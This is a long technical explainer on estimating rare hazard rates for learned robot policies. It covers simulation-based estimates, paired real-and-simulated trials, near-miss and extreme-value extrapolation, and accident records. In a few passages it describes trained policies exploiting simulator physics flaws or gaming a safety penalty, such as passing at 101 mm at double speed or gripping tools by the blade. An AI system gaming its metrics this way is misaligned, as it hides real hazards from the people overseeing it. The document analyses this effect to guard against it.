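The reflection example has this structure, with α = 0.5 and W = 2. For its 1,000 rollouts, the formula gives a 95% bound of about 1.8%, even though the estimate is 0.05%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last term, which allows for failures outside the suspect region. Plain simulation of 1,000 handovers with no failures would have given a bound of 0.30%. To bring the bound within 10% of the true rate, the builder would need about 360,000 rollouts with this method and about 600,000 with plain simulation, so requiring a guarantee removes most of the 2,000-fold saving.

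The estimate can look precise and still miss a type of failure. Suppose the policy also fails whenever the assembler wears a dark glove, which happens in one handover out of 1,000. The true rate is then 0.15%. Only the 500 of the 1,000 rollouts that use normal conditions can reveal this failure, and there is a 61% chance that none of them does. The builder would then report 0.05% with an apparent error of 3%. If one glove failure does turn up, it carries a weight of 2 and the estimate rises to 0.25%. Over many repetitions the estimates average 0.15%, but no single estimate is close to it. The bound of 1.8% is above the true rate in either case.

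For the walking robot, the 1% share of uniform draws lets a single step carry a weight of up to 100, and the weights of several steps multiply. Even if 100 were the highest possible weight for a whole rollout, the last term of the bound would be 0.7% for 120,000 rollouts, which is 20 times the estimated rate of the starting policy. The same network also selected the training terrain and determines when the improved policy takes over from the original one. He and colleagues consider it an advantage that the evaluation needs no separate model, but if the network underrates the danger of a kind of terrain, the training, the switching and the test will all neglect it.

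### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

These methods estimate the failure rate in the simulator, given assumed frequencies of operating conditions. According to DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a plain-language account of the Berkeley method, a claim about reality also requires that the simulator reflect the real system well enough and that the operating distribution be appropriate. For example, the walking robot's failure rate applies to bumps drawn uniformly from a grid, which is not the mix of terrain in any particular place.

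To correct for simulator error, a builder can run some of the trials twice, once in reality and once in a simulation of the same scene. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* does this with a technique from statistics called prediction-powered inference. The paper's method, SureSim, takes the average score from many simulations and adds the average difference between real and simulated scores in the pairs:

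estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

In one experiment, an arm trained to put a tomato on a plate had to pick up about 120 other objects, most of them toy kitchen items. Each attempt received a score from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (full success). The average was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in the paired simulations, so the correction was +0.058. Simulations with up to 700 further objects averaged 0.174, which the correction raises to about 0.23. If the simulator consistently gives scores that are too low, as here, the correction removes the bias.

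The gain was modest. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Getting the same width without simulation would have taken over 25% more real trials than SureSim used. For a more general policy called π0, the corresponding figure was a little over 20%. The uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of pairs, so adding simulations can narrow the interval only so far. When the researchers increased the simulations to 50,000 by reusing objects, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000.

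In one case SureSim gave no benefit. The π0 policy did so well at three starting positions that its average real score was 0.983, and the simulator could not predict which few attempts would go wrong. The differences between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did, so the correction added more noise than the simulations removed.

Hazard rates are an extreme version of that case. When the outcome is either event or no event, the variance of the real outcomes is about equal to the event rate, and the variance of the differences between real and simulated outcomes is about equal to the share of pairs that disagree. Simulation narrows the interval only if real and simulated outcomes disagree less often than the event occurs. For event B at one in 2,000, the simulator would have to predict individual handovers correctly more than 1,999 times out of 2,000. If the policy draws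 random numbers, the real and simulated runs also need the same draws, because otherwise even a perfect simulator would disagree with reality by chance. The SureSim experiments used the same random seed for both for this reason.

### The 3/n limit

An upper bound has a simpler limit. Every real event belongs to one of two groups, depending on whether the simulation of the same handover also fails. The real rate is the sum of the two:

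P(real event) = P(real event, simulation fails) + P(real event, simulation passes)

The first term can't exceed the overall failure rate in simulation, so

P(real event) ≤ P(simulation fails) + P(real event, simulation passes)

Running more simulations can make the estimate of the first term on the right as precise as the builder likes, but it doesn't improve the estimate of the second term, the probability that a real event occurs when the simulation passes. Estimating that term requires paired trials. If none of n independent pairs shows a real event with a passing simulation, the second term has a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, the same bound that n real trials without an event would give on the event rate.

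The table assumes a simulated rate of one in a million, known exactly.

| Pairs without a dangerous disagreement | Hours at the bench | Bound on dangerous disagreements | Bound on the real rate per handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 400 | 20 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 6,000 | 300 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 3 million | 150,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |

The simulated rate has no visible effect on the bound until the last row. In the earlier rows, a policy with a simulated rate of zero would have the same bound, and running a billion simulated rollouts instead of a million would not improve it.

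If the real handovers were all safe, the simulator does not lower the bound, because 400 clean handovers already give 0.75%. It can help when some of the real handovers were unsafe. Suppose three of the 400 were unsafe and the simulator reproduced all three. The Clopper-Pearson bound from the real trials alone is 1.93%. If the simulator puts the overall rate at 0.75%, the paired bound is 0.75% + 0.75% = 1.5%. The gain is small, but reproducing the events also helps in fixing them.

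The same limit applies to the motion predictor of Thumm and colleagues, because their 265 billion simulated placements cannot rule out collisions that the simulator would not produce.

### Assumptions that could lower the limit

A builder can get below 3/n only by assuming something about how the simulator errs, such as that its dangerous errors occur only under known conditions. Suppose they occur only with shiny tools, which come up in one handover out of 20. If the builder runs all 400 paired trials with shiny tools and finds no dangerous disagreement, the bound on such disagreements over all handovers is 0.75% ÷ 20, or about 0.04%. This bound holds only if the simulator never misses a failure with a dull tool. Checking that takes paired trials with dull tools, and the 3/n limit applies to those too.

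For graded quantities such as peak force, the builder can use a margin. If the real peak force in 400 paired handovers never exceeded the simulated one by more than 15 N, the builder might count a simulated handover as safe only if it stays at least 15 N below the trip setting. But the data are still consistent with up to 0.75% of future handovers exceeding that margin. Supporting a lower rate requires an assumption about how the differences between real and simulated force are distributed. If they followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 N, a margin of 30 N would fail about once in a billion handovers. A single slipped grip that added 60 N would show that this assumption was wrong, but 400 handovers may well not include one.

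Paired trials from earlier versions of the policy would increase n without new bench trials. Counting them assumes that the simulator's errors don't depend on the policy. That assumption is hard to defend if the builder retrained the policy in the same simulator, because a policy can learn to exploit flaws in the simulated physics.

A builder can also make the simulator deliberately pessimistic, with lower friction, slower braking and an assembler who never moves out of the way. This raises the simulated failure rate but makes it less likely that the policy will pass in simulation and fail in reality. Robotics researchers usually do the opposite. SureSim adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy succeeded as often as possible, which is reasonable for predicting task scores but would hide hazards.

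Engineers can build a believable pessimistic simulator for event A because they know which masses, speeds and delays make an impact worse. For event B, the error starts in the camera image, and nobody knows which lighting is the worst case for a particular neural network. A builder who needs to show a low rate for event B therefore has few options besides running more paired handovers to lower the 3/n limit.

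## Using near misses to estimate injuries

At the original bench, event B, the unsafe handover of a sharp tool, happens about once in 100 hours. An actual cut is rarer, because the assembler usually sees the blade and pulls back. A builder might wait years for enough injuries to count, but can count close calls within months. A near miss is an event that came close to harm but caused none, and safety engineers have long tried to turn near-miss counts into injury rates with one multiplication:

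injury rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss turns into an injury

The near-miss rate here includes the few unsafe handovers that cause an injury. If one unsafe handover in 50 cuts the assembler, the expected rate at the bench is 0.01 × 1/50 = 0.0002 cuts per hour, or one in 5,000 hours.

### Why the chance of injury is the hard part

Suppose the builder logs 6,000 hours and finds 60 unsafe handovers, none of which cut anyone. The near-miss rate is then 0.01 per hour, known to within about 25%. The chance that a near miss causes an injury is less certain, because 60 harmless cases are compatible with a chance as high as 3/60, or 5%. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 cuts per hour.

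The 6,000 hours without a cut are enough to give the same bound, 3/6,000 = 0.0005 per hour, because the 60 near misses cancel out of the calculation. Counting near misses improves the injury estimate only if the chance that a near miss causes an injury is estimated from data other than those 6,000 hours.

The chance that a near miss causes an injury could be estimated from injury records at other benches, staged handovers of a blunt dummy knife, or experiments on the force needed to break a finger. Thumm and colleagues took the equivalent factor for their motion predictor from simulation. Using any of these sources means assuming that the chance of injury is the same there as at the bench. But that chance depends largely on gloves, blade sharpness and how fast the assembler reaches for the tool, so it can change even when the policy doesn't.

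A builder who only needs an occurrence class can often skip the multiplication, because the assessor scores avoidance separately. The second factor matters when the builder wants to estimate injuries, or when the hazardous event is too rare to count directly. Event A, the hard contact, may be that rare at a bench where the robot behaves well. The near misses are then the times the arm passes close to the assembler without touching them.

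### Heinrich's ratio

The idea of a fixed ratio between near misses and injuries goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. If that ratio held everywhere, a company could estimate its number of major injuries by dividing its number of harmless accidents by 300.

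Later counts gave different ratios. Frank Bird's 1969 analysis of American accident reports found 600 near misses for each serious injury. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied five workplaces in the early 1990s and found 189 accidents without injury for each one that kept somebody off work for more than three days. The ratios differ partly because the three counts defined a serious injury differently.

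Accident type makes a larger difference. A fall from a roof is far more likely to kill than a trip over a cable, so a site's overall ratio depends on its mix of hazards. Linda Bellamy's 2015 analysis of Dutch workplace accidents found that the share of accidents that were fatal varied widely by hazard.

A single ratio for the bench could therefore mislead the builder. The numbers in this table are invented, with injuries resulting from one in 500 hard contacts and one in ten unsafe handovers.

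| Per 1,000 hours | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contacts | 290 | 150 |
| Unsafe handovers of sharp tools | 10 | 20 |
| All near misses | 300 | 170 |
| Expected injuries | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Near misses fall by 43% and injuries rise by about 45%. The builder has to keep a separate count and a separate chance of injury for each kind of event.

### Extreme value theory, step by step

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a series, such as the highest flood of each year. It offers a way to estimate the missing factor from the near misses themselves. The builder records how close each one came to causing harm, then extrapolates from those measurements to estimate how often harm would occur.

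For event A, the measure could be the gap between the assembler's body and the arm. The gripper has to come close to the hand in every handover, so the builder leaves it out and measures to the rest of the arm. The steps are then:

1. Divide the working time into equal blocks, here of one hour, and record the smallest gap in each.
2. Put a minus sign in front of each value, so that the closest approach becomes the largest number. A gap of 120 mm becomes −120, and contact is 0.
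3. Fit a generalized extreme value distribution to these hourly values. It has a location μ (roughly where a typical hour lies), a scale σ (how much the hours vary) and a shape ξ (how quickly extreme values die out).
4. Read off the probability that an hour's value reaches 0.

The chance that an hour's largest value stays below x is

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

and the chance of contact in an hour is 1 − G(0). When ξ is 0, the part in square brackets with its exponent becomes e^(−(x − μ)/σ).

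Suppose 200 hours without contact give μ = −120 mm, σ = 20 mm and ξ = 0. The chance of contact is then about e^(−6), or 0.0025 per hour, which is one contact in 400 hours. But with only 200 values, the 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.1 to 0.1, and the estimated chance of contact varies widely across that interval. The table also includes a second bench, where the arm usually stays 180 mm away.

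| Shape ξ | Typical closest approach 120 mm | Typical closest approach 180 mm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | one contact in 9,500 hours | one in 10 billion hours |
| 0 | one in 400 hours | one in 8,100 hours |
| 0.1 | one in 110 hours | one in 610 hours |

With no contacts in 200 hours, counting alone rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate above one contact in 67 hours. At the first bench, a cautious builder who uses the bottom row improves that bound by less than a factor of two. At the second bench, the improvement is about ninefold because the arm stayed well clear of the assembler. The method improves the bound most when even the closest approaches were far from contact, but the extrapolation is then also longest and hardest to check.

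A distribution with a negative shape parameter has an end point. At the first bench, a shape of −0.2 would put the end point at a gap of 20 mm and make the estimated chance of contact exactly zero, although nothing physical stops the arm at 20 mm.

The theory also assumes long blocks that resemble one another. An hour at the bench contains only about 20 handovers. Whole shifts would be better, but 200 hours contain only 25 of them. The peaks-over-threshold method instead uses every pass closer than some chosen distance, such as 150 mm, and fits a related distribution to how far each pass falls below that distance. It uses more of the data, but the result is sensitive to the chosen distance, and several close passes within one handover count as only one observation.

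A gap of zero means the robot touches a person, which may be harmless. To estimate injuries, the builder also needs the chance that a touch is hard enough to hurt someone.

### How road-safety researchers have tested it

Road engineers have used this method for about two decades because crashes at any one junction are too rare to learn much from in a few years. Their usual measure is time to collision, which is zero in a crash and otherwise is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction.

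Self-driving cars record the movements of the vehicles around them, which gives researchers a new source of data. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) used public recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars at six road sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Each recording lasts only 20 seconds, so it treated each pair of vehicles on a collision course as a block and kept the pair's smallest time to collision. This gave 422 values, with 45 to 108 per site.

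Waymo had removed locations and dates from the recordings, so there were no crash counts to compare with. The researchers instead checked, on data kept apart from the fitting, how many pairs came within a given time of colliding. Added up over the six sites, the results were:

| Time to collision below | Predicted pairs | Observed pairs | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 83 | 76 | 1.1 |
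| 0.7 s | 49 | 38 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 s | 22 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 s | 8.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 2 | 2.4 |

The counts in the last rows are small, but the overestimate tends to grow towards the crash boundary, where the method has to be accurate. The error is at least on the cautious side. Extrapolating to a time to collision of zero looks worse. With the San Francisco values, the simplest model's formula gives a 3% chance of a crash per pair, or about five crashes among 153 pairs of cars, a rate that would make city traffic unusable. Time to collision assumes that nobody brakes or swerves, but drivers react harder the closer they get, so the pattern among mild conflicts need not continue all the way to a crash.

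In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) later applied the method to 28 sections of Biscayne Boulevard in Miami and added near misses between vehicles and kerbs. Their validation scores range from 0.75 to 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score measures how reliably the model ranks riskier cases above safer ones, so a model that overstated every probability tenfold would score the same. Anis, Zhou and Lord warn against reading their risk figure as a prediction of observed crashes.

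Two more features of the Miami study matter for estimating a rate. First, its data set, Argoverse 2, deliberately over-samples unusual and busy scenes, and the researchers also dropped scenes without interaction. No weights correct for that selection, so the result describes risky moments rather than average traffic. Second, the fitted shape parameter for vehicle pairs at intersections was strongly negative, about −0.68. With the model's other variables set to zero, the distribution ends at a time to collision of 1.1 seconds, which makes a crash impossible, even though the recordings contain pairs at 0.11 seconds. Whether the model predicts any crashes therefore depends on its terms for variables such as speed and distance.

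Earlier work is more encouraging. The Waymo study cites papers from 2014 and 2019 in which extreme value models predicted crash frequency better than conventional statistical models did. Neither of the newer studies repeats that comparison, so we don't know how well their estimates match real crash counts. The newer studies also don't involve robot arms.

### Candidate measures for a robot

A surrogate measure is a continuous quantity, such as the smallest gap or the peak contact force, that stands in for rare injuries. Road safety researchers have tried dozens. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviewed 56 sources and concluded that no single measure is valid everywhere. For example, the simplest form of time to collision suits cars following one another, but not cars crossing paths. Robot builders will also need different measures for different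 events.

| Measure | Suits | Point of harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation below the protective distance | Event A | Gap of zero | Handovers require closeness |
| Contact force as a share of the ISO/TS 15066 limit | Event A | 100% | Intended contact also raises the force |
| Protective stops per hour | Event A | None, only a count | Changes with the stop settings |
| Human interventions per hour | Both | None, only a count | Depends on how alert people are |
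| Grip slip in millimetres | Event B, drops | The tool leaves the gripper | Misses tools offered point first |

The protective distance is the separation at which the robot must begin stopping to avoid contact. Recording how far inside it the assembler came gives a graded measure of near misses, but stopping the robot changes the data. If the control system halts the arm at 100 mm, the smallest gaps cluster just below 100 mm, and a distribution fitted to them reflects the stopping function more than the policy.

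Dividing the contact force by the ISO/TS 15066 limit for that body part puts contacts with the hand and the shoulder on one scale. On this scale, 100% is roughly where contact starts to hurt, which is still short of an injury. The builder can apply the block method directly to the largest percentage in each hour.

A small experiment shows that collisions can be hard to identify from force data alone. *LiHRA* (Plahl, Katranis and colleagues, 2025) recorded a person working with a robot arm in six scenes, three of which ended in a staged collision, and estimated the force from the torques in the arm's joints. The collision produced a clear peak in the handover scene but was less evident in the other two, because the arm's compliant controller absorbed part of the impact and the robot stopped before the force built up. Ordinary handovers, picking up a box and touching the table also produced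 peaks, and the unmodelled weight of the gripper added a constant error of a few newtons. A force log therefore needs accompanying video or timing data to distinguish a collision from a normal handover. Because the recordings total about seven minutes and the collisions were staged, they can help test a detector but can't be used to estimate how often collisions happen.

Protective stops are easy to count because the controller logs them, and each one is also a demand on a safety function. Counts of stops and interventions don't record how close the robot came to causing harm, so extreme value theory can't be used to extrapolate from them to injuries. Interventions are still useful evidence, such as an assembler grabbing the tool early or pressing the stop button three times a week, but their number could fall because the policy improved or because the assembler stopped watching.

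The builder can measure near-drops by how far a tool slides in the gripper before the grip holds again, and near misses with a blade offered point first by the blade's angle at release. Cameras may miss both measurements when a hand covers the tool. Salah and colleagues describe the same problem on roads, where tracking software tends to lose vehicles just where two of them are negotiating who goes first.

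### A collection of near misses without hours

Humanoid robots pose hazards that a fixed arm doesn't, such as falling on someone. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids from 48 papers, 15 industrial reports and 63 online videos, and identified 241 precursors, small deviations such as a slipping foot or a wavering grip that come before the event. Of the twelve types of event, falls onto a person were the most common, with 18 cases, followed by blows from an arm or torso, with 15. Eleven events were dropped objects or tools.

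The collection is a good guide to what a builder should log. For dropped objects, the typical sequence is a slight slip of the grip, an unstable wrist and a wrong estimate of the object's weight. For tool injuries, it is a trembling tool tip, an unsafe orientation and loss of control. About 73% of the events involved at least two overlapping precursors within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Two people coded the events and agreed closely, which suggests that others could use the same categories.

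These counts can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many hours of operation produced the 126 events. The 11 drops would give a rate of 0.011 per hour if they came from 1,000 hours, and a thousandth of that if they came from a million. The shares aren't reliable either. Falls may lead the list because they make better videos than dropped screwdrivers, so people film and publish them more often.

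The 73% is the share of hazardous events that had overlapping precursors, but forecasting requires the share of overlapping precursors that lead to a hazardous event. Suppose a robot shows two overlapping precursors six times an hour and has one hazardous event in 1,000 hours. That is 6,000 overlaps per event. If 73% of events follow an overlap, the chance that a given overlap leads to an event is 0.73/6,000, or about one in 8,200. Wen's collection can't be used to calculate this chance because it starts from events that became hazardous, so it doesn't count the overlaps that didn't lead to a hazardous event.

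Wen does propose a probability formula:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

Here m is the number of different precursors present, q is how many occurred in a short window, and the constants are a = 1.6, b = 2 and c = 1.2. One precursor gives 0.12, two give about 0.46 and three give 0.81. If these values were probabilities, a humanoid whose foot slips slightly ten times an hour would fall onto someone more than once an hour. The example sequence for that fall (foot slip, torso jerk, shift of the centre of mass) doesn't include a person standing nearby, so the formula gives 0.81 even in an empty room. Wen calls the formula heuristic and claims no experimental validation. It may be useful as an alarm that makes the robot slow down, but its output isn't suitable for estimating how often a hazardous event occurs.

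### When a surrogate is valid

A surrogate measure can stand in for injuries only if both come about in the same way. Suppose most close passes at the bench happen because the assembler leans in to look at the tray, while most hard contacts happen because the policy misjudges the position of a gloved hand. Fewer close passes would then mean that the assembler leans in less often, and the chance of a hard contact would not change. To check, the builder can label the cause of every close pass and every contact, including light ones, and compare the two lists. An extrapolation from close passes leaves out any cause that appears only among the contacts.

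Event B is weak in this respect because a reflection on the tray can make a normal handover dangerous without any intermediate stage. If no reflection occurred in the previous 200 hours, the smallest gaps and steadiest grips from that period contain no evidence of this hazard.

The relation between the surrogate and injuries also has to be stable across sites. Injuries are too rare to test this directly, but the builder can compare more common events, such as passes within 50 mm, passes within 20 mm and light touches. If a tenth of the passes within 50 mm also come within 20 mm at every bench, the builder has some reason to think the relation to injuries is stable too. Such ratios varied widely in the Waymo data. At one San Francisco site, three of the five pairs that came within 0.9 seconds of colliding also came within 0.5 seconds, compared with one of 14 at a Phoenix site. These counts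 are too small to settle whether the sites really differ, and a builder with only a few weeks of data may have the same problem.

### Training against the surrogate

The relation between the surrogate and injuries must also hold from one policy version to the next, and it is most likely to break when the builder trains the policy to improve the surrogate. Salah and colleagues describe how controllers can use surrogate measures as goals or limits while a vehicle drives. This is a sensible way to make a machine safer, but it can make the measure unreliable for estimating injuries.

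Suppose that in 1,000 hours the arm makes 500 close passes and five hard contacts. Four of the contacts begin as close passes that drift too far, and the policy causes the fifth by misreading where the hand is. The builder concludes that one close pass in 100 becomes a hard contact, then retrains the policy with a penalty for every pass closer than 100 mm. Close passes drop to 50, so the old ratio gives an estimate of 0.5 hard contacts in the next 1,000 hours. But the penalty only reduces the contacts that begin as close passes, from 4 to about 0.4. The policy still misreads hands as often as before, which adds one more contact, so the true number is about 1.4. That is much lower than the original five but nearly three times the estimate.

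The policy may also find easier ways to avoid the penalty. It might pass at 101 mm and twice the speed, which removes the near misses from the log but makes any contact more forceful. With a penalty on grip slip, it might squeeze every tool tightly, including by the blade. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Assemblers who get blamed for stopping the line will likewise report fewer interventions.

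A builder can protect the estimate by keeping at least one measure out of the training, the stopping rules and the choice between versions. If the penalty uses separation, the builder can still use contact force as evidence. Even then, the builder has to recount light touches after each retraining and check that the ratio of touches to close passes hasn't changed. In the example, the number of touches per close pass would have risen, showing the builder that the old ratio no longer applied.

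## What operating records and accident statistics show

A builder can estimate an injury rate from near misses only if they know how often such events lead to injury. Accident statistics are of limited help in finding that figure. They record injuries to people working around robots, but they rarely include how many hours those people were exposed and never include whether a learned policy was moving the arm.

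### Injuries that reach an official record

Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, collected 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which a robot injured its operator. In 191 of them the robot trapped or crushed part of the operator's body, and 134 were collisions. In 12, something such as a loose part or tool flew off the robot and hit somebody. These 12 are the closest match to event B in the records. Hands and fingers made up 31% of the injuries and the head or face 24%. Lee and colleagues say Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but they compare counts, and Korean factories use far more robots than most.

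Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 deaths. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact. Layne works at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017), NIOSH researchers had earlier identified 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. That count is about 50% higher, even though deaths are the hardest injuries to overlook. Layne kept only the cases in which a robot was clearly involved, which may explain part of the gap. NIOSH's overview page, *Robotics in the Workplace*, still gave the figure of 41 in mid-2026.

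Two other American sources cover nonfatal injuries. Since 2015, employers have had to tell OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, about any hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in those reports up to 2022, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. The newest and largest source is *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), in which three reviewers read 2,399 insurance claims picked out by a keyword search and found that 1,076 involved a robot. In 85% of those, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most a week of work.

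| Record | Years | Cases | Per year | What gets a case into the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 | 1.6 | A death at work |
| US severe injuries | 2015–2022 | 77 | 10 | Hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye |
| Korea | 2009–2019 | 369 | 34 | An official accident report |
| Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 54 | An insurance claim |

OSHA's severe-injury reports cover a much larger area than Ohio, but Ohio's state insurer received more than five times as many robot cases a year. Much of that difference must come from Ohio's lower reporting threshold. Even that threshold is too high for estimating how often event A happens, because a hard contact that leaves only a bruise will rarely lead to a claim.

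### What the records leave out

Suresh and colleagues could not calculate injury rates because many employers had no reliable count of employees. Even with a reliable count, the builder would still need the number of hours workers spent near robots, which none of these records include. OSHA publishes severe injuries per 100,000 full-time workers for each industry, but most of those workers may never go near a robot.

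Trends in accident counts are hard to interpret without hours of exposure. Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Layne found between seven and nine deaths in each period of five or six years. Robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, so the risk per robot has probably fallen. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but the count would also fall if factories employed fewer people around each robot.

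The records also don't distinguish a learned policy from a fixed program. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* notes that injury data has no standard code even for "robot", which is why all the American counts rely on keyword searches. Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to injury reports. That would help with conventional machines, but two arms of the same model can run different networks, and an arm's network can change over time, so a report would also need the policy version.

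The victims in the Korean accidents and the American deaths were often doing something other than routine work beside the robot. In Korea, 43% of the accidents happened during maintenance, and many of the 46% during operation involved unusual jobs, such as removing debris without stopping the robot. Among the 41 American deaths, 24 of the descriptions mention maintenance. The typical victim had gone into a space that was normally empty. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, such as "access to dangerous places or parts". The assembler at the bench, however, reaches into the arm's workspace as a normal part of the job.

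Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the Ohio claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but this figure gives little idea of how often a robot arm strikes a person who shares its workspace. Their label depends on the type of application, including welding and material handling, and for 55% of the claims they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. In 19% of the claims the robot had no power, so no controller could have caused the injury. The claims also include back strains from lifting parts and falls near the machine.

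### A rough rate from Finland

Estimating an accident rate requires the number of robots as well as the number of accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle et al., 2020) cites a Finnish study that provides both: 25 severe accidents with robots or manipulators from 1989 to 2006, three of them fatal, in a country with about 6,000 robots. Converting these figures to an hourly rate means guessing the average number of robots over those 18 years, which was presumably below 6,000, and the hours each one ran. Chance adds further uncertainty, because a count of 25 is consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 16 to 37.

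| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accidents | 16 | 25 | 37 |
| Average number of robots | 6,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Hours per robot per year | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Severe accidents per operating hour | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Operating hours per severe accident | 40 million | 11.5 million | 2.9 million |

The outer columns combine several unfavourable guesses and are not a confidence interval. They still show that the rate is uncertain by a factor of about 14, even before accounting for unreported severe accidents.

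The figure is per operating hour, but people were near these robots for only part of that time. If someone was within reach for 1% of the operating hours, the middle estimate becomes one severe accident per 115,000 hours of exposure. At 10%, it becomes one per 1.2 million. Winfield and colleagues report that production in Finland involved a lot of simple work within the robots' reach, so the share of hours with someone in reach may have been fairly high, but nobody measured it.

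An assessor shouldn't enter any of these rates as the occurrence of a hazardous event. They count severe injuries that happened despite fences, stop buttons and people jumping out of the way, while the occurrence class is for the event itself. They are more useful as a check on the finished assessment. If a builder's estimates for the bench imply one severe injury per 100,000 hours (50 years of single shifts), that rate is about what the Finnish figures give with people within reach 1% of the time, and roughly a hundred times the middle estimate per operating hour.

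Surgical robots have a better denominator, because hospitals count operations. Winfield and colleagues cite a study of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013, which included 1,391 patient injuries and 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million procedures. That is about one reported injury in 1,260 procedures. The injury and death counts are the weak point, because a report that a patient died during robotic surgery doesn't establish that the robot was at fault. A surgeon also steers the instruments throughout, so the rate can't be used as an estimate for a learned policy.

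### Hours behind a fence

Developers of learned and humanoid robots could fill the gap with their own operating records. The most informative public account covers safety design rather than how often hazards occur. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company adapted its humanoid, Digit, for warehouses and factories. Digit's third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Agility next added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell over if it lost contact with the controller. The company then put a safety controller on the robot itself, added a controlled stop for when communication fails, and gave staff on site a handheld control.

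The company concluded that this was still not enough to protect people nearby, so each Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers that separate it from employees whenever its motion or stability could endanger them. The fifth generation is meant to work without barriers, at a safe distance from people. The account includes no operating hours or incident counts.

Suppose a company reported 100,000 hours of robot operation behind barriers without a single contact between robot and person. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.00003 contacts per operating hour. But if the robot stops whenever somebody opens the gate, the number of exposure hours is zero. The record would then show that the fence works, but it would put no limit on how often the robot would hit a person working beside it.

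Fenced operating hours are even less informative for a learned policy, because it may move differently when a person appears. A conventional arm would follow the same path whether or not somebody stood next to it, so its fenced hours at least show where it goes. The learned policy's camera images in the cell contain no people, or only people at a distance, so they don't include a hand reaching into the tray, a sleeve across the lens or a colleague leaning over to look.

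Hours logged inside a fence are more useful for hazards that don't need a person to trigger them. A robot that drops a tool once in 200 hours in its cell will probably drop tools outside it too, and the builder can count every drop without risk to anyone. The same goes for falls by a humanoid. The builder can also mark where a worker would stand and count how often the arm sweeps through that space. If the worker's presence doesn't change how the policy moves, this count gives a rough lower limit on the contacts an inattentive worker would face.

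### Records that flatter the robot

Companies choose which operating figures to publish, and they mostly publish output. Figure, a humanoid maker, reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Agility reported the same month that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. Even if Figure's robots had caused no hazardous events in those 1,250 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such events would be 0.0024 per hour, or about five in a working year.

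Selective publication makes such records look better than they are. If 20 companies each run a robot for 500 hours, and every robot has a true rate of one hazardous event per 500 hours, about seven companies will have a clean record by luck. If only those seven publish, a reader who pools their records will see 3,500 hours without an event and calculate a 95% upper bound of 0.0009 events per hour. That is less than half the true rate of 0.002, even though every published figure is accurate.

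Some injured workers also don't file a claim. Suresh and colleagues list fear of retaliation, lost work time and poor understanding of the insurance system among the reasons. Their data leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. This omission matters because 29 of the 41 robot-related deaths that Layne found were at employers with more than 100 staff.

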